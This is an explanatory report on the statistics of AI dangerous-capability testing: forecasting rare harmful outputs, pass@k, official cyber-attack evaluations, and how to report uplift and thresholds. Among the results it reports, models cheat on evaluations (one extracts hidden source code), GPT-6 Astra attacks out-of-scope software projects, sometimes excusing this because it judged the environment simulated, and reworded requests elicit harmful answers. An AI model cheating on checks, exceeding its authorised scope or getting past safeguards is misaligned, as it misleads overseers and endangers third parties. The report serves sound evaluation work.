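| Fréchet | exp(−x^(−c)) for x > 0 | Falls like the power x^(−c) | Cauchy, with c = 1 |
| Weibull | exp(−(−x)^c) for x < 0 | Ends at a finite limit, which it approaches like a power | Uniform |

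Only the tail of the score distribution determines which extreme-value law applies. The power law for pass@k is the Weibull case with a lower bound instead of an upper one, because success probabilities cannot fall below zero and the constant a describes how densely they cluster near it.

A companion theorem covers all the scores above a high threshold. For the distributions in the table, the chance that such a score exceeds the threshold by more than y is approximately

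(1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ)

where s sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ corresponds to the Fréchet law and a negative one to the Weibull law, and as ξ approaches zero the formula becomes e^(−y/s), the Gumbel case. A tester can fit s and ξ to the highest scores in a sample and calculate the score that one query in a million would exceed.

That calculation extrapolates beyond the data, and tails that look alike in a sample can differ greatly at more extreme scores. Suppose 1% of scores exceed 5 and s is 1. If ξ is −0.2, 0 or 0.2, one score in 1,000 exceeds 6.8, 7.3 or 7.9 respectively. The highest of 1,000 scores varies between samples by more than the gaps between these values, so the three tails are hard to distinguish with a sample that size. But one score in a million exceeds 9.2, 14.2 or 31.5 respectively. The theorem also holds only in the limit, and a sample of 1,000 may not extend far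 enough into the tail for the formula to be accurate.

### Forecasting the most dangerous query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies the Gumbel case to language models. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled response shows the behaviour being studied. A query that never produces the behaviour in testing can still have a small elicitation probability, and the largest probabilities among the tested queries give some indication of what a bigger set would contain.

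They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which has no upper limit. If the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is roughly a straight line in ψ:

log(share above ψ) = d − cψ

Jones and colleagues fit c and d to the ten highest scores. They then set the share to 1/n, which forecasts the highest score among n queries as (log n + d)/c, and convert that score back into a probability. For example, if one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01% and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%, the line predicts about 0.6% for one query in 10,000 and 2% for one in 100,000.

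The reason given for choosing the Gumbel law is an analogy with training, where a model's error falls as a power of the compute used. This analogy is a reason to try fitting a straight line, but it doesn't prove that the tail is straight.

For the main test, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, for two Claude models and their base versions. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing a key fact, rather than the probability of any useful answer. They compared the method with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

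| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among n queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a given elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one target response in n queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The straight line's accuracy depended heavily on the size of the test set. In forecasts for 10,000 queries from a test set of 100, it did no better than the bell curve (an error of 2.15 against 2.10), but with 1,000 test queries its error fell to 1.29 while the bell curve's barely changed, at 2.03. The straight line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time and the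 bell curve's 72%, and an underestimate gives false reassurance.

In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term. The average forecast error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, partly because these probabilities were large, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale. When no test query succeeded more than half the time but some later query did, the forecast correctly warned of this 75% of the time.

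The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) varied. Its average error in predicting the highest probability was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. When Jones and colleagues combined answers to ten questions into one score, the two methods were about equally accurate.

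### Measuring very small probabilities

All of this depends on knowing the elicitation probabilities of the test queries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first show how much an evaluation can miss when it samples only one response per request. They sent 313 harmful requests, with no tricks or rewording, to five open models and graded the responses with StrongREJECT.

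| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one attempt | Requests with at least one in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The model always picked the most probable token in the single attempt but sampled at a temperature of 1 in the 10,000 attempts. The rise from 1.6% to 74.0% therefore reflects changes in both the sampling rule and the number of attempts. It may also include false successes, which accumulate over 10,000 attempts. Olmo's low figure suggests that StrongREJECT seldom flags plain refusals, but people rejected most of StrongREJECT's flags in the comparison described earlier.

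Drawing 10,000 responses per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw responses from a second, less safe model that produces harmful ones more often, then correct for the difference. Let T(x) be the probability that the model under test writes response x, S(x) the probability that the second model writes it, and h(x) either 1 if the grader judges x harmful or 0 if not. The quantity they want is the sum of T(x) × h(x) over all possible responses. Multiplying and dividing by S(x) doesn't change it:

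Σ T(x) h(x) = Σ S(x) × [T(x) / S(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the second model's responses, with each harmful response weighted by T(x)/S(x). Suppose the tested model responds harmfully once in 10,000 attempts and the second model half the time, and that every harmful response is 5,000 times as likely from the second model. About 250 of 500 responses from the second model will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. Their total weight is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.01%, the tested model's true rate. With 500 responses from the tested model itself, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful responses.

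The formula's estimates are correct on average if the second model can write every harmful response that the tested model can. But they are unreliable if the second model seldom writes a kind of harmful response that the tested model favours. Most estimates are then too low, and a few are far too high. The tester also needs access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most leading models.

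Angell and colleagues matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, but the comparison covers only probabilities that 10,000 responses can detect. They left out requests with no harmful response in 10,000, and a single harmful response in 10,000 is compatible with a true probability anywhere from 0.0003% to 0.06%. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which no feasible sample could confirm. An estimate of exactly zero has infinite error on a logarithmic scale. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes an error measure that stays finite at zero and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

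Angell and colleagues used these estimates to forecast the worst case among new queries, and the forecasts agreed well with the results. Their test was much easier than the one by Jones and colleagues. They reworded 309 requests 25 times each, then used a random 30% of the rewordings for the forecast and the other 70% for the check. The check set was little more than twice as large as the forecast set and contained other versions of the same requests.

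### What breaks a forecast

In each of these checks, the larger sample came from the same source as the smaller one, and the same grader or formula scored both. Real use can differ in ways that these checks can't detect.

A test may miss rare kinds of queries. If one query in 10,000 is unusually dangerous, a test with 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none, while a deployment with 100,000 will almost certainly include several. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the Gumbel-tail method to real user prompts that had been marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high, perhaps because one model wrote all their queries for a given substance from the same instructions, which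 leaves less room for rare kinds.

Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast's error into parts. Random noise in the highest test scores usually pushes the forecast up because of how the method places those scores on the line. The forecast is also too high when the tail thins out faster than the straight line, and too low when it thins out more slowly. If the sample is missing some kinds of query, the forecast is too low, and no formula can correct this when the common queries carry no information about the rare ones. To reduce the error, they train the model until its tail is closer to a straight line, which cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings.

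Users who learn from failure cause a similar problem. An attacker with a fixed success rate of 0.1% has a 10% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. If the attacker learns enough to double that rate after every ten failures, success within 100 attempts is almost certain. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such attackers from their forecasts, and Jones and colleagues tested only queries written in advance. Rewording alone can have a large effect. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would respond harmfully to one request about once in a million attempts, but 19% of the time to the most effective of 25 rewordings of that request. Even when users don't learn, repeated responses may not be fully independent. Broadwater (2026) warns in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* that the usual error margins are then too narrow.

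False successes can also hide a bad forecast. If a grader accepts 0.01% of failed attempts, 1% of impossible tasks will appear solved after 100 attempts and 63% after 10,000. A forecast that predicted this rise would pass a check against the larger sample, since both include false successes. Because the Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten highest scores, a few queries that regularly fool the grader could determine the whole fitted line.

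Tasks with a p of exactly zero put a ceiling on pass@k that a beta distribution can't represent, because its pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a test in which half the tasks had a p of 30% and half were impossible, so the true pass@1,000 was 50%. When they spread attempts evenly, their forecast was too high, because a small sample can't distinguish an impossible task from a very hard one. Directing the attempts at the unsolved tasks brought the forecast close to 50% much sooner. They also tried adding a separate group of impossible tasks to the statistical model.

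Even 10,000 attempts may not show whether a model can never solve a problem or would solve it only rarely. In the programming records that Singh and Singh used, Llama-3-70B failed all 10,000 attempts at 87 of 140 problems. If those problems are impossible for it, 71.3% of the set remains unsolved after 1,000 attempts. If each is instead assigned a tiny chance of success, following a standard statistical convention, the figure is 67.8%.

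## What official tests of dangerous capabilities can show

Government testers rarely have as many as 1,000 attempts to forecast from. A simulated attack on a company network can take a model many hours and 100 million tokens, so the UK's AISI often gives each model only about ten runs. Ten runs can show that a model can do something, but they give only a rough estimate of its success rate.

### Three successes in ten runs

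"The Last Ones" is the 32-step network attack that AISI also used in its experiments with token budgets, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs. A newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) finished it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the news site gentic.news reported 2 of 10, while AISI's later post gives 3 of 10.

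AISI published these counts without confidence intervals. The table adds exact 95% intervals and converts each interval's endpoints into the chance of at least one success in ten new runs.

| Model | Runs finished | 95% interval for the success rate | Chance of a success in ten new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% | 0 to 98% |
| GPT-5.5, earlier figure | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% | 23% to over 99% |
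| GPT-5.5, later figure | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 50% to over 99% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 50% to over 99% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 95% to over 99% |

With either figure for GPT-5.5, the intervals overlap too much to show whether it or the first Mythos checkpoint has the higher success rate. The newer checkpoint's result is much more conclusive about what an attacker could do with ten runs, because even the lowest success rate in its interval would almost guarantee a break-in to this network.

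The rise from 3 to 6 could easily be chance, even though it looks large. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a random split of the nine successes across the 20 runs would be at least this uneven 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). To differ from 3 of 10 at the usual 5% level, the newer checkpoint would have had to finish at least 9 of 10.

A test this small would also miss most real improvements. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, ten runs of each checkpoint would show a significant difference only about 12% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take nearly 50 runs of each. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, the nearly 100 runs would cost about $8,000.

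The newer checkpoint also finished "Cooling Tower", a network with industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 runs. The first checkpoint had never finished it, which gave AISI a second reason to think the newer one was stronger. If the first checkpoint also had ten runs there, an exact test that combines the results from both networks gives a p-value of about 0.07. That is fair evidence of an improvement, but it doesn't meet the usual 0.05 threshold.

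Whether a model is the first to finish also depends on how many runs each model gets. AISI gave some of the earlier models only five runs at the full token budget. A model with a 10% success rate would finish at least once in 65% of ten-run tests, but in only 41% of five-run tests.

### Steps completed

AISI also reports how many of the 32 steps each model completed on average. This average uses more of the information in each run than a count of full completions, in which a run that stops at step 30 scores the same as one that stops at step 5. Mythos Preview's first checkpoint averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

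Mythos completed every step in 3 of 10 runs and Opus 4.6 in none of 10, a difference with a p-value of 0.21. To test Mythos's six-step lead, we need to know how much the number of steps varied between runs. AISI doesn't give a standard deviation, but we can calculate a minimum for Mythos from its other figures. The ten Mythos runs completed about 220 steps, of which the three full runs account for 96, so the other seven averaged about 18. Even if all seven stopped at the same point, the standard deviation across the ten runs would be about 7 steps. If Opus 4.6's runs had a standard deviation of 4, the p-value for the six-step lead could be as low as 0.03.

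Average steps therefore give stronger, though not overwhelming, evidence that Mythos was better. Most of its lead came from the three runs in which it got past whatever stopped the other seven. In those seven unfinished runs, it got only about two steps further than Opus 4.6's average.

Steps are also an imperfect measure because they differ in difficulty and a model has to complete them in order, so 220 steps are nowhere near 220 independent results. One hard step can stop every run and hide what the model could do on later ones. The first Mythos checkpoint got stuck on the ordinary office systems in Cooling Tower, and AISI points out that this doesn't necessarily mean it is bad at attacking industrial systems. In its post on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, AISI adds that a run may stall because the model lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

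AISI's charts shade the range from the worst run to the best. Unlike a confidence interval, which narrows with more runs, this range can only widen. For normally distributed results, it averages 2.3 standard deviations with five runs, 3.1 with ten and 3.5 with 15. For three of the models in its chart, AISI had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and five beyond that, so their shaded areas would shrink by about a third at that point even if the runs varied as much as before.

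Some lines on the open-weight chart show a model's best attempt, while the rest show averages over ten runs. AISI labels the best-attempt lines, which matters because the two kinds aren't comparable. With a standard deviation of 7 steps, the best of ten runs would be about 11 steps ahead of the average, ignoring the limit at step 32.

AISI calculates intervals for its shorter hacking tasks. It recalculates each model's 80% time horizon on 1,000 random redraws of the tasks and runs, so the intervals include noise from both. But the suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six in every run, so redrawing them can never produce a failure. If those six were a random sample of long tasks, the exact interval for the share of such tasks that Mythos Preview can solve would still run from 54% to 100%.

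AISI used these estimates to calculate how quickly the best models were improving. In February 2026, it estimated that their time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The trend uses the most capable model at each date, so each point is the highest of several noisy scores, which can inflate it. A constant amount of inflation on the logarithmic scale wouldn't change the doubling time, but inflation that grew over time, for instance because AISI tested more models, would make progress look too fast. Such growth seems unlikely to account for much of a trend this steep.

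Small leads on the shorter tasks deserve more suspicion. Gentic.news reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a gap of 2.8 points. AISI's first post had reported 73% for Mythos on such tasks, so the model's two scores differ by 4.4 points, more than the gap between the models. The difference may come from different tasks or new runs, but either would be a reason not to rank the models on so small a lead.

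### Twelve successes in twelve runs

In December 2026, AISI published a result that sampling luck can't explain. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was reviewed by security specialists and has no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

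The exact intervals are 74% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72% to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The gap between them and Sol would be convincing even if Sol had only a few runs. If Sol had failed both of two runs, comparing it with GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes would give a p-value of 0.01, and failing all of five would give one below 0.0002. Sol's interval would be 0 to 52% with five failures and 0 to 26% with 12, both below GPT-6.2 Astra's.

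EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Leaving out such a run is fair if the fault had nothing to do with how the run was going. That isn't always true, because a slow run is exposed to faults for longer and may also be more likely to fail. Leaving the run out makes little difference here, since counting it as a failure would give 11 of 12, with an interval from 62% to 99.8%.

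The "five hours" in the headline of Constantin's article refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. More runs would probably have produced a faster record without any change in the model. The fastest time is still relevant to an attacker who starts 12 copies at once and needs only one to succeed, but that attacker must also pay for the other 11 until the first one finishes.

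The result is much weaker evidence about other networks. AISI turned off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. If Sol had the same extra access, the error can't explain why it failed where the newer models succeeded. But the error may have made the network easier to break into, and repeating the test 100 times with the same error would not show by how much.

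All 12 runs also took place on one network. They are a reasonable sample of how GPT-6.2 Astra behaves there, but Zero Energy is only one example of a well-defended company. Even if AISI had picked it at random from all such companies, one success would be compatible with the model being able to break into anywhere from 3% to 100% of them. For its earlier ranges, AISI similarly treats comparisons based on a few networks as weaker evidence than comparisons based on its larger set of short tasks.

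Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reached a more cautious conclusion about one of the same models. The security company found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not successfully attack fully hardened ones. AISI's result doesn't necessarily contradict this. The two testers may define a hardened target differently, and the extra access in Zero Energy could also explain some of the difference. Running the same model on both sets of targets, with the same budget and starting access, could settle whether the results conflict, but more runs on either set alone would not.

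### From a test score to a decision

Developers have to turn such results into decisions, but their thresholds often don't specify a success rate. For example, OpenAI says that a model reaches its Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

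The word "can" doesn't specify how many attempts are allowed. A model that succeeds once in 100 runs can carry out an attack in one sense, but a buyer who needs a reliable tool would say that it can't. "Many" and "hardened" also need interpretation. A test such as Zero Energy can inform the decision, but experts have to judge whether the network is hard enough and whether the attack was new.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that the model's preliminary results were too strong to rule out the Critical level. Failing to rule out a level is different from showing that a model has reached it. A tester can establish that a model is dangerous from the low end of the interval for its success rate, but has to use the high end to rule the danger out. Ten failed runs leave a high end of 31%, so a small test can support a claim of danger much more easily than a claim of safety. By December,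 OpenAI had gone further and rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical at its launch, and AISI said that the Zero Energy results supported that rating for both models, as Constantin reports.

Expert judgement also becomes more important when models get almost everything right. Irregular reports average success rates by type of task. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85%. A perfect score shows that the model is at least as good as the test requires, but not how much better it might be. On evading detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%, a difference that a few runs could easily reverse. Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra solved one scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before. That claim requires only one success, so more attempts make it more likely without raising the expected average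 success rate.

AISI and Irregular both measured what the model can do. OpenAI relies partly on safeguards to keep users from getting the model's help with cyberattacks, and it reports the strength of those safeguards as an average over requests. OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of attempts to trick the model into helping, compared with 59% for Sol.

How much protection this gives against someone who keeps trying depends on how the 8.5% is spread across requests. If every request had the same 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts at a request would succeed 59% of the time. Six attempts against Astra would then succeed about as often as one attempt against Sol, which failed to refuse 41% of requests. If 8.5% of the requests always got through and the others never did, repetition would add nothing. We can't tell from the average alone which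 case is closer to the truth, or how often the model's answer would have been useful to a criminal.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document published with the model, supports its claim of greater robustness with offline tests and a programme in which internal and external testers look for ways around the safeguards. OpenAI then fixes the weaknesses they find and checks that the known tricks no longer work. These checks can catch old problems that return, but they can also overstate how well the model would handle a new trick, just as a prompt's score on the questions used to tune it can overstate how well it would do on new ones.

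Some official scores depend more on how testers handle cheating than on the number of runs. When METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's time horizon on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent program. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

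AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. How testers count cheating can change the result considerably. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in four of ten runs, cheats in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 70% if the tester counts cheating as success, 40% if the tester counts it as failure, and 57% if the tester drops those runs. A tester who overlooks the cheating will report 70%. On a test of ordinary programming, 40% is probably the most useful figure. But on a test of hacking ability, breaking into the test environment may show some of the skill the tester wanted to measure.

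### Four violations in 49 runs

An official test can also count how often a model does something its instructions don't allow. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test by AISI. AISI gave models difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment and recorded whether they attacked software projects that were not part of the exercise. The models could not reach real systems, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off.

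GPT-6 Astra reached the most serious stage of such an attack in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI ran each scenario five times, and runs of the same scenario may have similar results. But even if all five always had the same result, so that the 90 scenarios gave only 90 independent results, the gap between 29% and 6% would be more than four standard errors. The gap between Sol and GPT-5.5 is less certain because GPT-5.5 had fewer scenarios. If it had 50 runs, for example, never reaching that stage would be compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.

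Souly and colleagues then added one sentence to the instructions in ten scenarios, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The number of runs with the most serious violation fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. The exact intervals are 37% to 66% and 2% to 20%, so the sentence clearly helped in these scenarios, and by much more than the usual noise between reruns. Anyone who quotes a violation rate for GPT-6 Astra therefore has to say which instructions the model had.

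These are the ten scenarios that most often led GPT-6 Astra to go out of bounds in early testing. AISI ran them again for the published results, so any early luck that helped get them chosen should not inflate the new counts. But they are still unusually provocative, so 4 of 49 is not an estimate of how often the model would go out of bounds in ordinary work.

Even a low rate per run can matter to a company that runs many agents. The table shows what the estimate and both ends of its interval would imply if every run faced a new scenario of the same kind.

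| Violation rate per run | Chance of at least one in 10 runs | Chance of at least one in 50 runs | Expected number in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (low end) | 21% | 69% | 23 |
| 8.2% (4 of 49) | 57% | 99% | 82 |
| 19.6% (high end) | 89% | over 99% | 196 |

The table can use an average rate because each run has a different, randomly chosen scenario. If the company ran one scenario repeatedly, the result would depend on which scenario it chose. For example, if all four violations came from a single scenario, the other nine might never produce one.

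The chance of at least one success is a suitable measure when a hacker needs only one. When agents cause harm by accident, every violation counts, whether or not anyone recognises it. Over 50 runs at the rates from the main test, Sol would have a 95% chance of at least one violation and GPT-6 Astra would be almost certain to have one. The models look nearly the same on this measure, but the expected number of violations is 3 for Sol and about 15 for GPT-6 Astra.

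The true rates could be higher or lower than AISI measured. Some runs used up their budget before the model could reach the most serious stage, so longer runs might have produced more violations. But GPT-6 Astra often reasoned that parts of its environment were simulated, and sometimes cited this to justify going ahead. Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of its behaviour, and possibly some of the increase over earlier models. They also found that the model sometimes attacked targets it had described as probably real, and that some of the errors it claimed to see in the simulation did not exist. More runs in the same simulation would narrow the interval around 8.2%, but they would not show what the model does when it is convinced its targets are real.

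## How to report uplift and set thresholds

A result such as 3 successes in 10 runs can guide a decision only if the tester knows how many attempts a real attacker could make and which result would call for action. Testers have no agreed way to determine either. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), the International Network's best-practice document, does not cover how to interpret results. It also leaves AI agents, for which the number of attempts often matters most, to other guides.

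### Matching the number of attempts to the attacker

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest published rule for choosing k, based on whether the attacker can start again from scratch. Someone looking for flaws in a program on their own computer can reset it after every failure, so the right score is pass@k, with k set by the attacker's budget. Someone attacking a login page that locks accounts leaves traces. Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt in such cases, so the right score is pass@1. Pass@k also requires that the attacker can recognise a success, as hackers usually can.

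Many attacks fall between these cases, because a failed attempt may or may not alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the defenders independently detect it with probability d, which ends the series. Let S be the chance that the attacker ever succeeds. Either the first attempt succeeds, or it fails unnoticed and the attacker is back at the start, so

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

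and therefore

S = p / (p + d − pd)

With p = 5% and d = 10%, S is 34%. Such an attacker could make ten attempts on average before detection, but S is lower than the pass@10 of 40% because the number of attempts varies, and the occasional long series doesn't make up for the many short ones. An attacker who is also limited to ten attempts would succeed 27% of the time.

| Per-attempt success probability p | Detection 1% | Detection 10% | Detection 50% |
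|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 5% | 84% | 34% | 10% |
| 20% | 96% | 71% | 33% |

If detection is certain, the formula gives p, which is the one-attempt rule of Wei and colleagues. The formula also accounts for improvements in avoiding detection, which pass@k does not measure. Halving d from 10% to 5% raises the result from 34% to 51%, nearly as much as doubling p, which raises it to 53%. A test of attacks on live targets should therefore measure how often defenders notice the model as well as how often it succeeds. The formula assumes d stays constant, so it overstates the attacker's chances if each failure makes the defenders more alert.

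An attacker with one chance at the real target may still be able to practise on a copy. Wei and colleagues trained a model on 33 of its own successful runs at practice tasks, and its success rate on new tasks of the same kind improved. A test for this sort of attacker should allow practice and then measure pass@1 on a fresh target.

Earlier evaluations used very different values of k. Wei and colleagues list 3 for the hacking benchmark Cybench, 10 for a joint British and American test of OpenAI's o1, 12 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records pass@5 in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts would score 6% at k = 3 and 45% at k = 30.

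It is better to stop raising k when the score levels off or when k reaches the number of attempts an attacker could afford, whichever comes first. Wei and colleagues recommend raising k until the score levels off, and showing that it has. But when tasks vary in difficulty, pass@k can keep rising for thousands of attempts, far beyond what an attacker could pay for.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says that attackers also vary in their ability to use elicitation methods, their expertise in writing prompts and judging outputs, and their access to computing power. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to match the elicitation capabilities of the relevant attackers. It mentions adapting the computing power used during a test but sets no number of attempts. A tester may need a different k for a lone criminal than for a government.

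### Uplift as a multiple of attempts

Uplift in percentage points depends on k even when the model's improvement is fixed. The table shows a tool that raises p from 1% to 2% on one task.

| Attempts k | Success without the tool | Success with the tool | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% | 8.7 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 63.6% | 24.1 |
| 500 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 0.7 |

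A developer could make the tool look harmless by reporting the gain at k = 1 or k = 500, or impressive by reporting it at k = 50. Publishing the whole curve would prevent this.

It also helps to report how many times as many attempts the attacker would need without the tool. If that multiple is m, the two chances of failing every time must be equal, so (1 − p₁)^(mk) = (1 − p₂)^k, where p₁ is the success probability without the tool and p₂ the probability with it. The solution is

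m = ln(1 − p₂) / ln(1 − p₁)

which is 2.01 here at every k. This measure follows from the arithmetic, but the idea of expressing a gain as a quantity of some resource is not new. AISI's protocol cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would.

For a set of tasks, the multiple can change with k, so the tester has to read it from the two curves. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, GPT-4o's score with one attempt lay between the DeepSeek model's scores with one attempt and with five, so the DeepSeek model needed more than one attempt but fewer than five to match it. No multiple exists if one model can never reach the other's score. For example, the hypothetical model A can solve only half of its tasks, so it will never match a model that solves 52%. In such cases, the report should give the largest number of attempts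 compared.

The multiple also makes it easy to compare methods at equal cost. The earlier tool that raised p from 5% to 20% is worth 4.4 times as many attempts, slightly less than its fivefold cost. The multiple is less useful when detection limits how many attempts an attacker can make. At d = 10%, raising p from 1% to 2% raises the chance of ever succeeding from 9% to 17%, and the report should include both of those figures.

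Part of Wei and colleagues' best-known result comes from comparing scores on different numbers of attempts. They report that less than $36 of computing improved an agent's score on beginners' hacking tasks by more than 40%, relative to a baseline of 58% on one attempt. In the setting where the attacker can reset the target, the improved score allows several attempts. The comparison fairly measures what $36 buys an attacker, but not the uplift from better prompts or tools. Their comparison at equal k is better evidence of that uplift. An agent that rewrote its prompt after each failure solved more tasks than one that just tried again. NIST's *New Report* warns more generally that common ways of reporting benchmark results can conflate different notions of performance.

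### Ruling a capability in or out

The formula for pass@k determines how many runs are needed to rule out a danger. Suppose a model fails all n attempts at a task. The 95% upper bound on p, its success rate per attempt, is the value at which this would happen 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since pass@n is 1 − (1 − p)^n, its upper bound is 95% for any n, so even a thousand straight failures are compatible with a 95% chance of at least one success in the next thousand attempts.

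The tester therefore needs many more attempts than the attacker. To show that pass@k is below a limit B, the number of straight failures has to be at least

k × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − B)

| Attempts the attacker can make | To show pass@k is below 50% | Below 10% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 29 | 299 |
| 10 | 44 | 285 | 2,981 |
| 100 | 433 | 2,844 | about 29,800 |

AISI estimated that a long network attack costs $85 a run, so 285 runs would cost about $24,000 for one task. Showing that a model is dangerous costs much less, because three successes in ten runs are enough to put the one-sided 95% lower bound on pass@10 at 60%.

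A safe model can easily fail a rule-out test. If its true pass@10 is 5%, half the limit of 10%, it has a 23% chance of completing 285 attempts without a success. Even at a pass@10 of 1%, the chance is 75%. A tester who wants to clear safe models reliably needs to plan more runs and allow for a few successes.

These bounds cover only the setup the tester used. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can set lower bounds on a model's capabilities but never upper bounds, because nobody can tell whether the elicitation was as good as possible. Its example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of a benchmark's buffer overflow flaws (a common kind of memory error) in its first published test. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% with several. More runs of the original setup would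 only have made the 5% estimate more precise.

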